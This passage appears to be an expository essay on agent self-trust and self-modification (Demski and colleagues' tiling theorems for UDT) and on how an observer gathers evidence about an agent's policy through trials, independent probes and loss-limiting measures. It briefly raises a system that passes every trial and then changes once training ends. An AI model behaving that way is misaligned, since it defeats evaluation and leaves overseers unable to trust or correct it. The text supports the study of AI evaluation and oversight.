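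A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once and presses green. The proof that it tiles is short, but Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because one calculation determines every choice, leaving no later decision to trust. They also prove a result for UDT 1.0 by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because the agent in effect trusts itself on the basis of its belief that its decisions are good.

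Their third theorem replaces that assumption with five others. "Limited self-modification" means that each modification fixes the agent's response to only one other observation, and cannot force further modifications. "Fine-grained fairness" means that forcing a later action is worth exactly as much as taking that action without force. "Action coordination" means that the agent is certain its best later action is also part of the best pair of actions. The other two assumptions concern how the agent thinks about its own choices:

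- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will take whichever action its decision rule selects. It need not know which action that is.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** "Argmax" means the option with the highest expected utility. The agent expects at least as much from "my later self does its part of the best pair, whatever that is" as from the best pair of actions it can name.

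Suppose the agent considers an action now that would force it to take action b later. The proof then compares expected utilities in five steps:

1. By fairness, modifying itself is worth as much as an action that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, combined with freely taking b later.
2. This cannot be worth more than the best pair of a present action, without modification, and a later action.
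3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best present action combined with "later I do my part of the best pair".
4. By action coordination, "my part of the best pair" is the same as "my best action".
5. By knowledge of its decision procedure, the agent already expects to take its best action later, so this condition adds nothing. The modification is worth no more than the best present action without it.

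The theorem respects the Vingean principle because the agent trusts a decision rule and never predicts the action. The failure of Wyeth's self-trust theorem seemed to suggest a similar approach, in which the agent trusts a procedure instead of a forecast. But Demski and colleagues criticise faith in joint argmax because the agent must know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

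Suppose an agent will later go left or right, and currently estimates the value of going left at 0.7 and of going right at 0.4. It hasn't finished comparing them, and thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it will go left. It therefore expects 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 from leaving the choice open and 0.7 from forcing itself to go left, so it would rather modify itself. Its doubts may be reasonable, but they violate the assumption. An agent that expected 0.9 from its later choice would satisfy the assumption, even if that choice actually earned 0.4.

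Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and say that such theorems are far from being practical advice. A more important limit for an observer is that all the expected utilities come from the agent's own beliefs. The agent in the room would not want to modify itself to open the door, so its trust in its later self would preserve the mistake.

### Evidence about the alternatives

The observer needs evidence that would look different if the agent's policy were poor. Jacovi and Miller call trust based on a system's behaviour "extrinsic", and describe it as trust in the way people evaluated the system. Only a system able to keep the contract could pass a good evaluation. Data from ordinary use are realistic, but they provide little evidence about actions the agent avoids, and nobody controls which situations arise. Designed tests can directly cover situations that ordinary use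 may miss.

The swimmer stayed at home because it expected to sink, so the most informative trial is to put it in the water with a lifeguard present. Staying is worth 0.5 and a successful crossing is worth 1, so jumping in is better if the swimmer succeeds more than half the time. A swimmer that succeeded only half the time would have about a 3% chance of five successes in a row, so five in a row are fairly strong evidence that jumping in is better. A stricter contract, such as failing less than once in a hundred crossings, would take 299 trials without a failure to establish at the 5% level by the same reasoning.

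The trials must also resemble the real crossing. If the swimmer panics only in cold water, no number of trials in a warm pool will reveal it. A system might also pass every trial and then change, like the lever that could become deadly once training ended.

Some alternatives are too dangerous to try, but an observer may be able to check the agent's beliefs about them independently. Suppose someone sends a probe through the door of the room, and its report is wrong 10% of the time whichever world lies behind the door. If it reports heaven, the probability of heaven rises from 0.05 to

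0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

Opening the door is now worth 0.32, so the agent should open it. A single imperfect report has changed its decision, which a million steps in the room could not do. The chance of hell is still 68%, and an observer who cannot accept that risk can send more probes. Three independent reports of heaven would raise the probability of heaven to 0.97. An agent that started with a one-in-a-million probability of heaven would need six such reports before it opened the door.

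These calculations hold only if the probes' errors are independent of one another and of the belief under test. A simulator built from the agent's own world model would show hell behind the door 95% of the time, whatever was there, so its results would only repeat the prior even though they looked like new evidence.

If neither trials nor checks can settle the question, an observer can still limit the loss from a mistake. The expected loss is at most δR, where δ is the probability of a poor policy and R is the range of outcomes, so reducing R lowers this bound even if δ stays the same. Suppose the swimmer wears a rope, and someone can pull the swimmer back to the island if it starts to sink. A failed crossing is then worth 0.45 instead of 0. If the chance of success is s, jumping is worth s + 0.45(1 − s), which exceeds the 0.5 from staying when s is above 1/11, compared with 1/2 without the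 rope. The observer then needs much less evidence about the swimmer, but needs evidence that the rope will hold.
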